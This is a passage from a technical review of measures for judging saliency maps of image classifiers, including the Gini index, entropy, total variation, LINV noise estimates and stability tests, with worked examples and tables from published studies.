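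Normalised entropy can give similar scores to very different large maps. To compare images of different sizes, researchers often divide entropy by its maximum, $\ln N$ for $N$ pixels. If a fraction $q$ of the pixels shares the importance equally, the result is $1 + \ln q/\ln N$. In a map of 224 by 224 pixels, this is 0.94 when half of the pixels share the importance and still 0.79 when only a tenth do. Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*. They trained decoders to predict, from brain scans, how an image model represents the picture a person is looking at, and mapped which parts of the picture mattered to the match. Normalised entropy was high for all of their models and didn't separate them. Differences appeared only when they made the maps coarser by keeping the maximum of each block of pixels. The entropy then fell for models trained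 to resist small malicious changes to the image, but stayed about the same for the standard model.

Two simpler measures use the min-max scaled map. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) takes the mean of the scaled map, where lower means sparser. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* (2022) divides the maximum by the mean, so higher means sparser. For a two-valued map, the measures equal $q$ and $1/q$, so neither has the turning point that makes min-max variance ambiguous. But a single extreme pixel can distort both. In the earlier five-pixel example, raising the last value from 6 to 96 increases the ratio of maximum to mean from 2 to about 4.5.

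*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) explains predictions through concepts, which are patterns that the network has learned to recognise. It scales the concept scores to an absolute sum of one, computes their deviation over the predictions on a test set, and averages this over the classes. It holds that explanations are easier to understand when this variation is low and there are few concepts to study. This isn't evidence that low pixel variance means a focused explanation, because the deviation is computed on concept scores over many predictions and not on the pixels within one map.

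### The case for conciseness

The usual argument for concentrated maps is that people can take in only a limited amount of information. Suwal and colleagues argue that a sparse map is easier to understand because it leaves out irrelevant features. *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods* is more cautious, saying only that one could argue this for maps that highlight few elements of the image. In *NoiseGrad*, Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) take the Gini index from a 2020 paper by Prasad Chalasani and colleagues on concise explanations, which dealt with networks trained to resist malicious inputs. They also cite Umang Bhatt, Adrian Weller and José Moura, who proposed entropy as a measure of an explanation's complexity in 2020. If two maps are equally faithful, it makes sense to prefer the one that is easier to understand.

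There is also some evidence that more concentrated maps tend to be more faithful. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, trained networks to recognise the decade to which a map of annual temperatures belongs, and scored explanation methods against a random explanation. Three methods did well on both faithfulness and complexity: Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient multiplied by the input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad did worse on both. Two of the three successful methods multiply by the input, which may partly explain the result. Bommer and colleagues standardised the temperatures, so a place with an average temperature has an input value near zero and receives little credit from these two methods. *SCAAT* (2023)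 likewise claims that training networks on images with altered irrelevant pixels makes their maps both sparser and more faithful.

These results concern particular methods and networks. Low concentration would count as a fault in general only if the model based its decisions on few pixels.

### When the evidence covers the whole image

That assumption is doubtful for satellite and aerial photographs, where a class such as forest or farmland can fill the picture. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025) examined it on three collections of these photographs in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*. They argue that the Gini index and entropy come from work on everyday photographs, where a few distinctive features define an object, and that both can underrate an accurate map of a class that covers a large area.

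Klotz and colleagues give the example of an image labelled "forest" in which trees cover nearly everything. Occlusion, the patch-masking method, highlighted the whole forest, and its map had a Gini index of 0.08. LRP highlighted a small area, and its map had an index of 0.47. The researchers consider the Occlusion map easy to read although it highlights most pixels, and the LRP map compact but misleading.

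The example shows that a map with a low Gini index can be legible, but it is weaker evidence that the LRP map was wrong. Klotz and colleagues themselves note that a small region may hold all the information needed to recognise a class that fills the image, and a network might use only that region. Occlusion was also bound to give a broad map, because the patches were 50 by 50 pixels, moved in steps of 10, in an image of 120 by 120. Even if the network had relied on one pixel in the middle, the patches covering it would have spread its importance over a square 90 pixels wide.

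Concentration can also depend on the size of the object. LRP divides a fixed total, the class score, among the pixels. In an image with a large area of farmland and a small built-up area, the network gave both classes similar scores. The values per pixel reached 0.02 for farmland and 0.18 for the built-up area, because LRP divided about the same total among fewer pixels in the built-up area. A concentration score will tend to favour the explanation of the smaller class, even though the method and the network are the same.

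The evidence may also be spread out when a network has to recognize that something is absent. *DeepBand* describes a network that reads test strips on which a line appears if a substance is present. When the substance was absent, masking patches of the image produced a wider and more diffuse map around the control line, the line that shows the test has worked. *DeepBand* compares this to a person searching the whole area before concluding that there is no faint line. The comparison is speculative, but it's plausible that no small group of pixels could establish that a line is missing.

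Klotz and colleagues then compared five explanation methods on 1,024 images from each collection. Besides Occlusion, LRP and Grad-CAM, they used LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses when parts of the image are hidden, and DeepLIFT, which divides up the difference between the outputs for the image and a baseline. They measured faithfulness with Faithfulness Estimate, which correlates the importance of removed pixels with the drop in the output, and IROF, which removes whole segments, most important first, and tracks the output. The scores below are averages over the three collections. Higher is better in every column, so the simplest maps score highest in the entropy column.

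| Method | Gini index | Entropy score | Faithfulness Estimate | IROF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| LRP | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| LIME | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Occlusion | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

Occlusion has the least concentrated maps by the Gini index and the best Faithfulness Estimate, but DeepLIFT, which has the most concentrated maps by the same index, ties with Grad-CAM for first place on IROF. Five methods are too few to establish whether more concentrated maps are more or less faithful, and Occlusion may have an advantage on Faithfulness Estimate because both the method and the metric hide pixels and measure the output. The two measures of concentration also rank the methods differently, with LRP second on the Gini index and last on entropy.

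Klotz and colleagues also tested how reliable the measures are. A reliable measure's scores should stay steady when slight noise leaves the prediction unchanged and shift when stronger noise changes it. On a scale from 0 to 1, entropy scored 0.63 and the Gini index 0.57, while the best measure, a stability measure, scored 0.79. Both concentration measures changed too little under the strong noise. The faithfulness measures did no better, with 0.56 for Faithfulness Estimate and 0.60 for IROF, so the comparison of faithfulness in the table is uncertain.

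### When a compact map is in the wrong place

Moving a bright spot from the object to an empty corner does not change the map's pixel variance, Gini index or entropy. *Guided AbsoluteGrad* (2024) therefore argues that an evaluation needs to consider both localisation and visual noise, and proposes a test that does. Fong and Vedaldi had avoided the problem by comparing the sizes of regions that had the same effect on the network's score.

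Bykov and colleagues found that the most concentrated maps can be the worst at highlighting the right part of the image. They pasted handwritten digits onto randomly chosen photographs, so the background gave no clue to the digit and a good map should highlight the digit. They compared plain gradients with SmoothGrad and two methods of their own, NoiseGrad and FusionGrad. NoiseGrad averages maps after adding noise to the network's weights, and FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. Lower values are better only in the last column, which gives maximum sensitivity.

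| Method | Gini index | Localisation | Faithfulness | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.627 | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.579 | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 |
| FusionGrad | 0.572 | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.531 | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 |

Plain gradients have the highest Gini index and the worst score on every other measure. The differences in faithfulness are small compared with the spread of about 0.15 in each method's scores, but the gap in localisation is substantial. Averaging probably spreads isolated peaks over neighbouring pixels, as the box blur did, which lowers the Gini index even when more of the important pixels fall on the digit. SmoothGrad's maps are the least concentrated, but they are not the best either.

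A low Gini index is also hard to interpret. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (2026), which counts a high index as better, notes that a low one may come from either a low-resolution map or a noisy one. But pure noise doesn't have an especially low index. If every pixel is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, the absolute values have a Gini index of $\sqrt{2}-1$, or about 0.41. Squaring the values raises it to $2/\pi$, about 0.64, although the map is still pure noise. Squaring also makes a map look more focused without changing the ranking of its pixels by absolute value, so the deletion and insertion scores based on that ranking stay the same.

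Cruder ways of concentrating a finished map can also damage the ranking. *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2024) shows a plain gradient map with a Gini index of 41.6%. Sparsifying it afterwards raised the index to 71.5%, but its score on a test that removes the most important pixels first fell from 100% to 17.2%. Training the network to have sparser gradients instead gave an index of 70.0% and a removal score of 100%. The two sparse maps were thus almost equally concentrated but differed almost sixfold in how well they represented their network's gradient. The training variant with the sparsest maps also did not score best on a test of whether a model picks up features relevant to its task.

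Faithfulness can improve without any change in concentration. Suwal and colleagues pruned a trained network that recognises American traffic signs, removing about 10 to 20% of its weights. When they did not retrain the network afterwards, the Gini index of its maps changed by less than 0.01 for all three explanation methods they tried. But for plain gradients, removing the pixels that the maps ranked highest reduced the network's accuracy faster than before pruning. The new maps also looked clearer to Suwal and colleagues, with the outlines of pedestrians standing out, but they did not test this with readers. The Gini index ignores where pixels are, so it could stay the same even if pruning moved importance from scattered pixels to the outline of a figure.

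## Variation between neighbouring pixels

Pixel variance, the Gini index and entropy depend only on a map's values, not on where they are. For example, a 4 by 4 checkerboard and a 4 by 4 split map, with ones in the left half and zeros in the right, each contain eight ones and eight zeros. Both therefore have a pixel variance of 0.25, a Gini index of 0.5 and an entropy of $\ln 8$, or 2.08. But the checkerboard is as rough as a map of ones and zeros can be, while the split map has a single edge. To capture that difference, a measure has to compare each pixel with its neighbours.

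### Total variation

Total variation adds up the absolute differences between all pairs of vertical and horizontal neighbours:

$$\mathrm{TV}(A) = \sum_{i,j}\lvert A_{i+1,j}-A_{i,j}\rvert + \sum_{i,j}\lvert A_{i,j+1}-A_{i,j}\rvert$$

A 4 by 4 map has 12 horizontal and 12 vertical pairs of neighbouring pixels. In the checkerboard, all 24 pairs differ by 1, so the total variation is 24. In the split map, only the four pairs that straddle the middle differ, so the total variation is 4.

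Total variation does not penalise sharpness itself. If each row of the split map fell gradually, as in (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), it would still fall by 1 overall, so the total variation would still be 4. Blurring a long straight edge therefore does not reduce total variation, but blurring a speck does, because it lowers the peak that the values rise to and fall from.

Total variation depends on the direction of an edge. An edge down the middle of a 224 by 224 map has a total variation of 224. An edge from corner to corner is only 1.41 times as long, but on the pixel grid it is a staircase with a total variation of 446.

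Total variation also depends on the scale of the map's values and on the map's size. Doubling every value doubles the total, and a larger map has more pairs to add up. Dividing by the number of pairs corrects for the larger count but makes enlarged maps score as smoother. If software enlarges a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid to 224 by 224 by repeating each cell, the total variation becomes 16 times larger and the number of pairs 274 times larger. The average difference between neighbours therefore falls by a factor of about 17, although the map contains no new information.

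Scafarto and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by thresholding the map before they measure it. They use Otsu's method, which picks the cut-off that makes the values within each of the two groups as similar as possible. Pixels above the cut-off become 1 and the rest become 0. The total variation is then the length of the boundary around the bright regions, counted in pixel sides. They interpret a higher total variation as a sign of a noisier map.

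Thresholding removes all gradual variation, however, so a map that fades from bright to dark can get the same score as one with a hard edge in the same place. The score then measures fragmentation, but it also grows with the size of the object. A solid bright square of 100 by 100 pixels has a boundary of 400 pixel sides, the same as 100 isolated bright pixels.

Scafarto and colleagues used the measure to study calibration, which adjusts a trained network's confidence so that, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration left the thresholded total variation unchanged or lowered it, and the largest drop, about tenfold, was for Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. That search includes a penalty on total variation. Calibration changes the network's score but not the penalty, so part of the drop may come from a change in their relative weight.

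### Noise estimates borrowed from photography

LINV is $-\log_{10}(\sigma^2)$, and Myana and colleagues estimate the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in two ways, both adapted from methods for photographs. LINV-C slides a 3 by 3 filter over the map:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&1\\-2&4&-2\\1&-2&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{36\,n}\sum_{p} z_p^2$$

Here $z_p$ is the filter's response at pixel $p$, which is the weighted sum of the nine values in the 3 by 3 block centred on that pixel. The outermost pixels have no complete block, so the sum over $p$ leaves them out, and $n$ is the number of pixels that remain. The squared weights add up to 36, so if the map consists of independent noise with the same variance everywhere, dividing by 36 gives that variance on average.

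In the checkerboard, an inner pixel with the value 1 has zeros on its four sides and ones at its four corners, so the response is 4 + 4 = 8. For a pixel with the value 0, it is −8. The squared responses of the four inner pixels add up to 256, and dividing by 36 × 2 × 2 gives $\sigma^2 = 1.78$ and a LINV-C of −0.25. The estimated noise variance is about seven times the variance of the map itself because this filter responds most strongly to a checkerboard.

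The filter's response to the split map is zero everywhere. All the map's rows are the same, so if the weights (1, −2, 1) give $r$ on one row, the three rows of the filter contribute $r$, $-2r$ and $r$, which sum to zero. The estimated noise variance is therefore zero and LINV-C is infinite. The same happens for any straight vertical or horizontal edge, and for stripes. Columns that alternate between 1 and 0 have a total variation of 12 on the 4 by 4 grid, but their estimated noise variance is also zero.

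Corners and diagonal edges count as noise. Each corner of a bright rectangle of height 1 produces four responses of 1 or −1. A diagonal edge produces responses of 1, −3, 3 and −1 in every row it crosses, and their squares add up to 20. A clean diagonal edge from corner to corner of a 224 by 224 map gives an estimated noise variance of 0.0025, the same as 123 isolated specks of brightness 1 on a black map.

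Image researchers have long known about this weakness. The filter measures, up to a constant factor, what remains after fitting a quadratic surface to the nine pixels. Nielsen (1999), in *An Extension to a Filter Implementation of a Local Quadratic Surface*, showed that this remainder is low for horizontal and vertical lines and edges but not for diagonal ones. He proposed adding a rotated copy of the filter, and after inspecting a test image he preferred this extension for estimating salt-and-pepper noise (isolated bright and dark pixels). If stripes should also count as noise, he preferred a filter that compares each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. LINV-C uses only the unrotated filter.

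LINV-P works with small square patches instead of single pixels. It comes from Chen, Zhu and Heng (2015), in *An Efficient Statistical Method for Image Noise Level Estimation*, who observed that the patches of a clean photograph tend to resemble one another. A few basic patterns, mixed in different proportions, can reproduce most of them. Noise, in contrast, varies equally in every possible direction. The procedure is as follows:

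1. Cut the image into patches and write each one as a list of numbers.
2. Compute the covariance matrix of these lists and its eigenvalues, which measure how much the patches vary along each independent pattern.
3. Compare the mean of the eigenvalues with their median. If the mean is higher, remove the largest eigenvalue and compare again.
4. When the mean equals the median, take the mean as the noise variance.

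Suppose the eigenvalues are 9, 4, 1.1, 1 and 0.9. Their mean, 3.2, is greater than their median, 1.1, so the largest eigenvalue, 9, is removed. The remaining four have a mean of 1.75 and a median of 1.05, so the 4 is removed too. The last three have a mean and median of 1, which is the estimate. The large eigenvalues come from the structure of the image, and the small, similar ones come from the noise.

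Chen and colleagues use overlapping patches of 8 by 8 pixels, while Myana and colleagues use patches that do not overlap. A 224 by 224 map has 47,089 overlapping patches of that size, but would have only 784 if they did not overlap. The smaller number may not matter much, because Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 samples were enough for the approximation their method relies on.

Myana and colleagues report that LINV-C and LINV-P agree closely on their maps, and conclude that either can be used alone. For ResNet101, for example, ERIG scores 16.81 on LINV-C and 16.78 on LINV-P. But the two measures can disagree completely. LINV-C scores a large checkerboard as the worst possible noise. If the same checkerboard is cut into 8 by 8 patches that do not overlap, all the patches are identical, so every eigenvalue is zero and LINV-P is infinite. LINV-P therefore counts a repeated texture as structure.

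### Expected frequency

Mehrpanah and colleagues describe roughness in terms of waves. A Fourier transform breaks a map down into waves of different spatial frequencies: low frequencies make up broad shapes and high frequencies make up fine grain. Squaring the strength of each wave gives its power. They average the power over all directions, which leaves one value $S(\omega)$ for each frequency $\omega$, and rescale these values so that they add up to 1. The expected frequency is then the average frequency weighted by power:

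$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

A lower value means a smoother map. Before the transform, they replace each pixel's value with one based on its rank, because they think the sizes of explanation scores can be uninformative. Multiplying a map by a positive constant therefore doesn't change its expected frequency, though it does change its total variation and LINV.

The table compares the measures on four 4 by 4 maps, each with eight ones and eight zeros. In the "opposite quarters" map, the ones fill the top left and bottom right 2 by 2 blocks. The last column gives the frequency of the variation around the mean, in cycles per pixel. The calculation omits the ranking step, which is unnecessary for maps with only two values.

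| Map | Total variation | Noise variance (LINV-C) | LINV-C | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 24 | 1.78 | −0.25 | 0.71 |
| One-pixel columns | 12 | 0 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| Opposite quarters | 8 | 0.11 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Split map | 4 | 0 | Infinite | 0.25 |

Total variation and frequency rank the four maps in the same order. LINV-C ranks them differently because it detects noise in the opposite quarters, where four corners meet, but none in the columns, which vary much more between neighbouring pixels.

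Power contains no information about position. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as an advantage because shifting a map doesn't change its score, but it also means that very different maps can have the same power at every frequency. A single bright pixel on a black map has equal power at all frequencies, and so, on average, does pure noise covering the entire map.

### Does LINV measure something new?

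Myana and colleagues tested whether LINV measures anything that the Gini index and entropy do not. They scored six explanation methods on six networks with LINV and five other measures, which they call concentration measures. Three of these are the Gini index, normalised entropy and the entropy of the grey levels (how evenly the pixels are distributed over 256 shades). The other two are based on JPEG compression, which works well on maps with backgrounds that vary little. One is the size of the compressed file relative to the uncompressed one, and the other is the error that compression introduces.

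These are some of their results for ResNet101. A higher LINV-C means a cleaner map, and a higher Gini index means a more concentrated one. In the other columns, lower values mean the map is more concentrated or more compressible.

| Method | LINV-C | Gini index | Normalised entropy | Grey-level entropy | JPEG size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERIG | 16.81 | 0.747 | 0.875 | 4.23 | 0.267 |
| SmoothGrad | 10.14 | 0.600 | 0.997 | 6.68 | 0.493 |
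| IDGI | 9.43 | 0.835 | 0.891 | 4.53 | 0.279 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 7.97 | 0.804 | 0.998 | 4.60 | 0.327 |
| Blur Integrated Gradients | 6.65 | 0.730 | 0.998 | 5.67 | 0.387 |
| Integrated Gradients | 6.59 | 0.699 | 0.998 | 5.94 | 0.396 |

The concentration measures rank the methods differently. Guided Integrated Gradients has the second most concentrated maps by the Gini index but, by a small margin, the least concentrated by normalised entropy. IDGI ranks first on the Gini index on five of the six networks, while ERIG ranks first on normalised entropy on all six. According to Myana and colleagues, this is because IDGI's maps have a few pixels with very high values on a noisy background, and ERIG's have no such pixels but a less noisy background.

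LINV does not agree closely with any of the concentration measures. Its rank correlation with them over all 36 combinations of method and network is at most 0.66, and at most 0.43 without ERIG, whose LINV is far above that of every other method. The disagreement is clearest for SmoothGrad. On all six networks, its maps are the most diffuse by the Gini index, grey-level entropy and both JPEG measures, yet by LINV they are cleaner than those of Integrated Gradients, Blur Integrated Gradients and Guided Integrated Gradients.

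Some of SmoothGrad's advantage comes from scale. The five concentration measures use a picture of the map, with its values rescaled for display, whereas LINV uses the raw values. Dividing each method's maximum sensitivity by its relative input stability gives an estimate of the maps' relative lengths, as in the earlier comparison of ERIG and IDGI. By this estimate, the maps from Integrated Gradients on ResNet101 are about 17 times longer than SmoothGrad's, which would account for 2.4 of the 3.5 points between their LINV-C scores. On MobileNetV4 and DeiT3, the estimated difference in length accounts for nearly the whole gap. The estimate is rough because it treats averages over many images as if they came from one, but it suggests that SmoothGrad's maps are not always much cleaner relative to their size.

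Myana and colleagues also say that scrambling a map's pixels makes its LINV much worse but leaves its Gini index and both entropies unchanged, which is true for most maps. They reject the JPEG measures because a map with sharp object boundaries may compress less well than a blurred one without being noisier. But LINV-C has a similar fault, as the diagonal edge shows.

Myana and colleagues adapted LINV to explanation maps, invented the method that LINV ranks first, and designed and ran the test. The test shows that LINV differs from measures of concentration, but not that it measures noise. One could check this by adding a known amount of noise to a map and seeing whether LINV recovers that amount, as Chen and colleagues did for their estimator on photographs.

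### Denoising or blurring

Even an estimator that passed such a test would face a harder problem with real explanation maps. Chen and colleagues call estimating noise from a single image fundamentally ill-posed, and say that images with rich textures are especially difficult. A noisy photograph at least has a clean counterpart, the image the camera would have recorded without noise, but a plain gradient has none. Recomputing the gradient for the same image and network gives the same map, including the grain, so calling the grain noise is an interpretation.

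An explanation map can be correct and still vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. Suppose a model takes a 4 by 4 image and outputs the sum of the eight pixels on the white squares of a checkerboard, ignoring the other eight. The derivative is 1 for each pixel the model uses and 0 for each pixel it ignores, so the gradient map is the checkerboard. This map contains no error, yet it has the highest total variation and expected frequency and the lowest LINV-C of the four maps in the table.

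Replacing each value with the average of a 2 by 2 block gives 0.5 everywhere, because every block contains two ones and two zeros. Total variation and the estimated noise variance drop to zero, the best possible score, but the map now gives the pixels the model ignores as much importance as the ones that determine its output. SmoothGrad would not change the original map, because this model's gradient is the same at every input. But one cannot tell from the roughness scores which kind of averaging produced a smooth map.

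Real networks are not checkerboards, but some of them do use fine detail. Mehrpanah and colleagues cite evidence that networks built on ReLU sometimes rely on individual pixels. Suppose a map is black except for one such pixel, with the value 1. A 3 by 3 box blur lowers its total variation from 4 to 1.33 and raises its LINV-C by 2.26. The improvement is exactly the same if the pixel is a meaningless speck. (If software then stretches the blurred map back to the range from 0 to 1, its total variation rises to 12, but LINV-C still improves, by 0.35.)

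Measures computed from the finished map alone cannot be used to distinguish denoising from blurring. They also all favour a constant map, which has no content. Such a map has a total variation of zero, no power above frequency zero and an infinite LINV.

ERIG's high scores may partly reflect this. A LINV-C of 16.81 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 4 × 10⁻⁹. If the network's output rises by 1 between the baseline and the image, the average pixel of a 224 by 224 ERIG map has a value of 2 × 10⁻⁵, about 5,000 times the noise. For IDGI, whose values add up to the same total, the estimated noise is about as large as the average pixel value. Neighbouring pixels in an ERIG map may therefore be almost equal before any stretching for display.

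Tests that run the network can add information, but the usual ones don't establish whether a less noisy map is a better explanation. ERIG's LINV is 6.7 to 10.5 points higher than the next-best method's, so its estimated noise variance is at least five million times lower. On three faithfulness tests, however, its average lead over the strongest competitor is only 0.44%. Myana and colleagues explain that removing noise can't improve these scores unless it changes the ranking of the pixels. They also warn that lower noise doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation.

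Scafarto and colleagues suspect that the deletion test favours methods that highlight whole regions over methods that highlight fine detail. This is likely in their version of the test, which deletes a pixel by replacing the 11 by 11 patch around it with a blurred copy. Each deletion affects up to 121 pixels, so being accurate to the single pixel does little to improve a map's score. A smoother map can then do better on both total variation and deletion without being more accurate.

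*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) maps how individual pixels in a training image influenced a later prediction, and averages about 50 noisy copies to smooth the maps. The paper says it is uncertain whether the fluctuations this removes encode real features of the model or come from limitations of the explanation method.

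## Variance between repeated maps

To find out how repeatable a map is, researchers compute it several times and change something between the runs, such as the image, a setting of the explanation method, or the training of the network. If they obtain $n$ maps $A_1, \dots, A_n$ in this way, each pixel $i$ has a variance of its own:

$$V_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(A_{k,i}-\bar{A}_i\right)^2$$

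Here $\bar{A}_i$ is the pixel's average over the $n$ maps. Pixel variance compares the pixels of a single map with one another, and neither it nor roughness gives any information about $V_i$.

The checkerboard model, which adds up the white squares of a 4 by 4 image, has a very rough map, but the map is the same for every image, so $V_i$ is zero everywhere. A second model adds up the left and right halves of the image separately and outputs the larger sum. Its gradient is 1 for every pixel in the brighter half and 0 for the rest, which is the much smoother split map. But if the halves are almost equally bright, darkening a single pixel can make the other half the brighter one and switch all 16 values in the map. If half of the repeated maps have their 1s on the left and half on the right, $V_i$ is 0.25 for every pixel.

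### Small changes to the image

Most stability measures compare the map $A(x)$ of an image $x$ with the maps of slightly altered images $x'$. (The word has other uses. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) calls an explanation stable if adding a few features to it rarely changes the prediction.) Myana and colleagues use three such measures:

$$\text{Maximum sensitivity} = \max_{x'}\,\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert$$

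$$\text{Local Lipschitz estimate} = \max_{x'}\,\frac{\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}$$

$$\text{Relative input stability} = \max_{x'}\,\frac{\lVert A(x)-A(x')\rVert\,/\,\lVert A(x)\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert\,/\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

The double bars stand for length, and the maximum is over all images in which no value differs from the original by more than a radius $r$. Lower is better for all three.

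Suppose that in the two-halves example every pixel has the value 0.5, except for one on the left with 0.505. Darkening that pixel by 0.01 switches the map. The map moves by $\sqrt{16} = 4$, so the Lipschitz ratio is $4/0.01 = 400$. The original map has a length of 2.83 and the image a length of about 2, so the relative measure is $(4/2.83)/(0.01/2)$, or about 283, which means the map changes by about 283% for each 1% change in the image.

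If the halves were closer in brightness, an even smaller change would switch the map, so the Lipschitz ratio has no upper limit. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), which introduced maximum sensitivity, points out that the ratio can be unbounded for gradients of ReLU networks, but maximum sensitivity stays finite if the map's values do. The relative measure comes from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022).

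Researchers have to estimate the maximum because they can't try every possible $x'$. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018), the source of the Lipschitz estimate, suggests searching for it with general-purpose optimisers, since many explanation methods can't be differentiated. It uses the results only to compare methods, because a reasonable value depends on the application. Myana and colleagues instead drew 50 random perturbations for each of 100 images, with $r = 0.1$, and kept the largest result for each image.

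This kind of sampling makes the local Lipschitz estimate nearly proportional to maximum sensitivity. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each one shifts by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the standard deviation of each shift is 0.0577, and the length of the whole perturbation is almost always close to $0.0577 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} = 22.4$. The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore about maximum sensitivity divided by 22.4. The published figures for Integrated Gradients on ResNet101 fit this, with a maximum sensitivity of 0.6872 and a local Lipschitz estimate of 0.0307, a ratio of 22.4.

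Random perturbations can also miss the worst case. Myana and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which an optimiser looked for perturbations that changed the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. On ResNet101, this roughly tripled the maximum sensitivity of Integrated Gradients and IDGI. ERIG remained the most stable of the three methods they attacked on every network, but not always by as much. On EfficientNet, its relative input stability went from 1.27 to 14.24, and its lead over the better of the other two methods fell from tenfold to 4.6-fold. (The comparison is approximate, because the attack results are medians.)

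### Estimated noise as a substitute for stability

These measures require a lot of computation. For a method that takes 200 steps from baseline to image, 50 perturbations of each of 100 images require a million passes through the network. Myana and colleagues therefore propose LINV as a substitute. They reason that noise and instability both come from the irregular gradients of neural networks.

The table gives the rank correlations between LINV and all three stability measures. Positive values mean that cleaner maps tend to be more stable. The ranges cover both versions of LINV.

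| Combinations included | Maximum sensitivity | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.92 to 0.93 | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| 30, without ERIG | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.86 to 0.89 | 0.17 to 0.23 |

The high correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. The two measures behind them are almost the same, for the reason just given, so they count as only one confirmation. Both also depend on scale, as LINV does. The agreement on the measure that corrects for scale depends largely on ERIG.

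Among the other five methods, the one with the best LINV score is often not the most stable. Blur Integrated Gradients has the best relative input stability of the five on all six networks but never ranks above third on LINV-C. On ResNet101, SmoothGrad has the highest LINV-C of the five and the worst relative input stability.

Even between two versions of the same method, the one with the higher LINV can be less stable. Myana and colleagues tried a variant of ERIG in which the temperature falls along the path. On ResNet101, the variant's maps were cleaner, with a LINV-C of 19.77 instead of 16.81, but its maximum sensitivity was about 720 times worse and its relative input stability about 98 times worse. On the other five networks, both LINV and stability got worse. They also replaced ERIG's black baseline with one made by shuffling windows of the image. On EVA-02, a transformer, this raised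 LINV-C from 20.13 to 24.62, the highest of the 12 baselines they tried, but relative input stability worsened from 1.6 to 47.5.

### Variance as the explanation

VarGrad, a method from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), treats variation between repeated maps as the explanation itself. It uses the same noisy copies as SmoothGrad but takes the variance of each pixel's gradients instead of their average. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) writes this as the average of the squares minus the square of the average:

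$$\mathrm{VG}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_k)^2 - \mathrm{SG}_c(x)^2$$

A pixel is bright in a VarGrad map if its gradient varies a lot. The same variation would count against a plain gradient map in a stability test.

For the checkerboard model, whose gradient never varies, the VarGrad map is completely blank, although half of the pixels determine the output. More generally, if the noise is small, expanding the gradient to first order gives

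$$\mathrm{VG}_c(x)_i \approx \sigma^2 \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial^2 S_c}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right)^2$$

The gradient cancels, leaving only second derivatives. For $f = 100x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2^2$, VarGrad gives $x_1$ a value of 0 and $x_2$ a value of $\sigma^2$, even where a change in $x_1$ affects the output far more. VarGrad therefore highlights pixels whose influence depends on the image's current values, including pixels that matter only in combination with others. This is a legitimate kind of importance, but it differs from what a gradient map shows.

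There is little evidence on whether people find VarGrad maps helpful. In *NormLime*, Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020) asked online workers which of four maps best showed the pixels that distinguish a handwritten digit from the others. Of the 1,660 votes from 83 usable questionnaires, VarGrad received 151, SmoothGrad 132, LIME 438 and the researchers' own method 939. But each map summarised a whole class of digits, which the researchers note VarGrad and SmoothGrad were not designed to do.

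### Retraining the network

A map can also change when the network is trained on different examples. Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, studied how SmoothGrad's noise level $\sigma$ affects this change. In their theory, the stability error measures how much the map can change, in the worst case, when one of the $n$ training examples is replaced.

For plain gradients, they prove an upper limit on the stability error that shrinks in proportion to $1/(n-1)$ and grows with the number of training steps. For SmoothGrad, the limit contains an additional factor proportional to

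$$\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}\right)^{1/(\beta c+1)}$$

where $\beta$ describes how sharply the training loss curves and $c$ sets the size of the training steps. Doubling $\sigma$ lowers the limit, but by less than half. Since these are only upper limits, they do not prove that SmoothGrad's actual error is lower for a given network. The proofs also assume a smooth loss and training steps that get smaller over time.

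Greater stability reduces what Ye and Farnia call fidelity, meaning closeness to the unsmoothed map rather than faithfulness to the model. They define the fidelity error as the expected distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, again in the worst case, and prove that it is at most proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{m}$ for an input of $m$ values. A large fidelity error may do no harm if the fluctuations that smoothing removes are meaningless.

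A different definition gives a different picture. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations*, tests whether a map predicts the network's response to random changes in the image:

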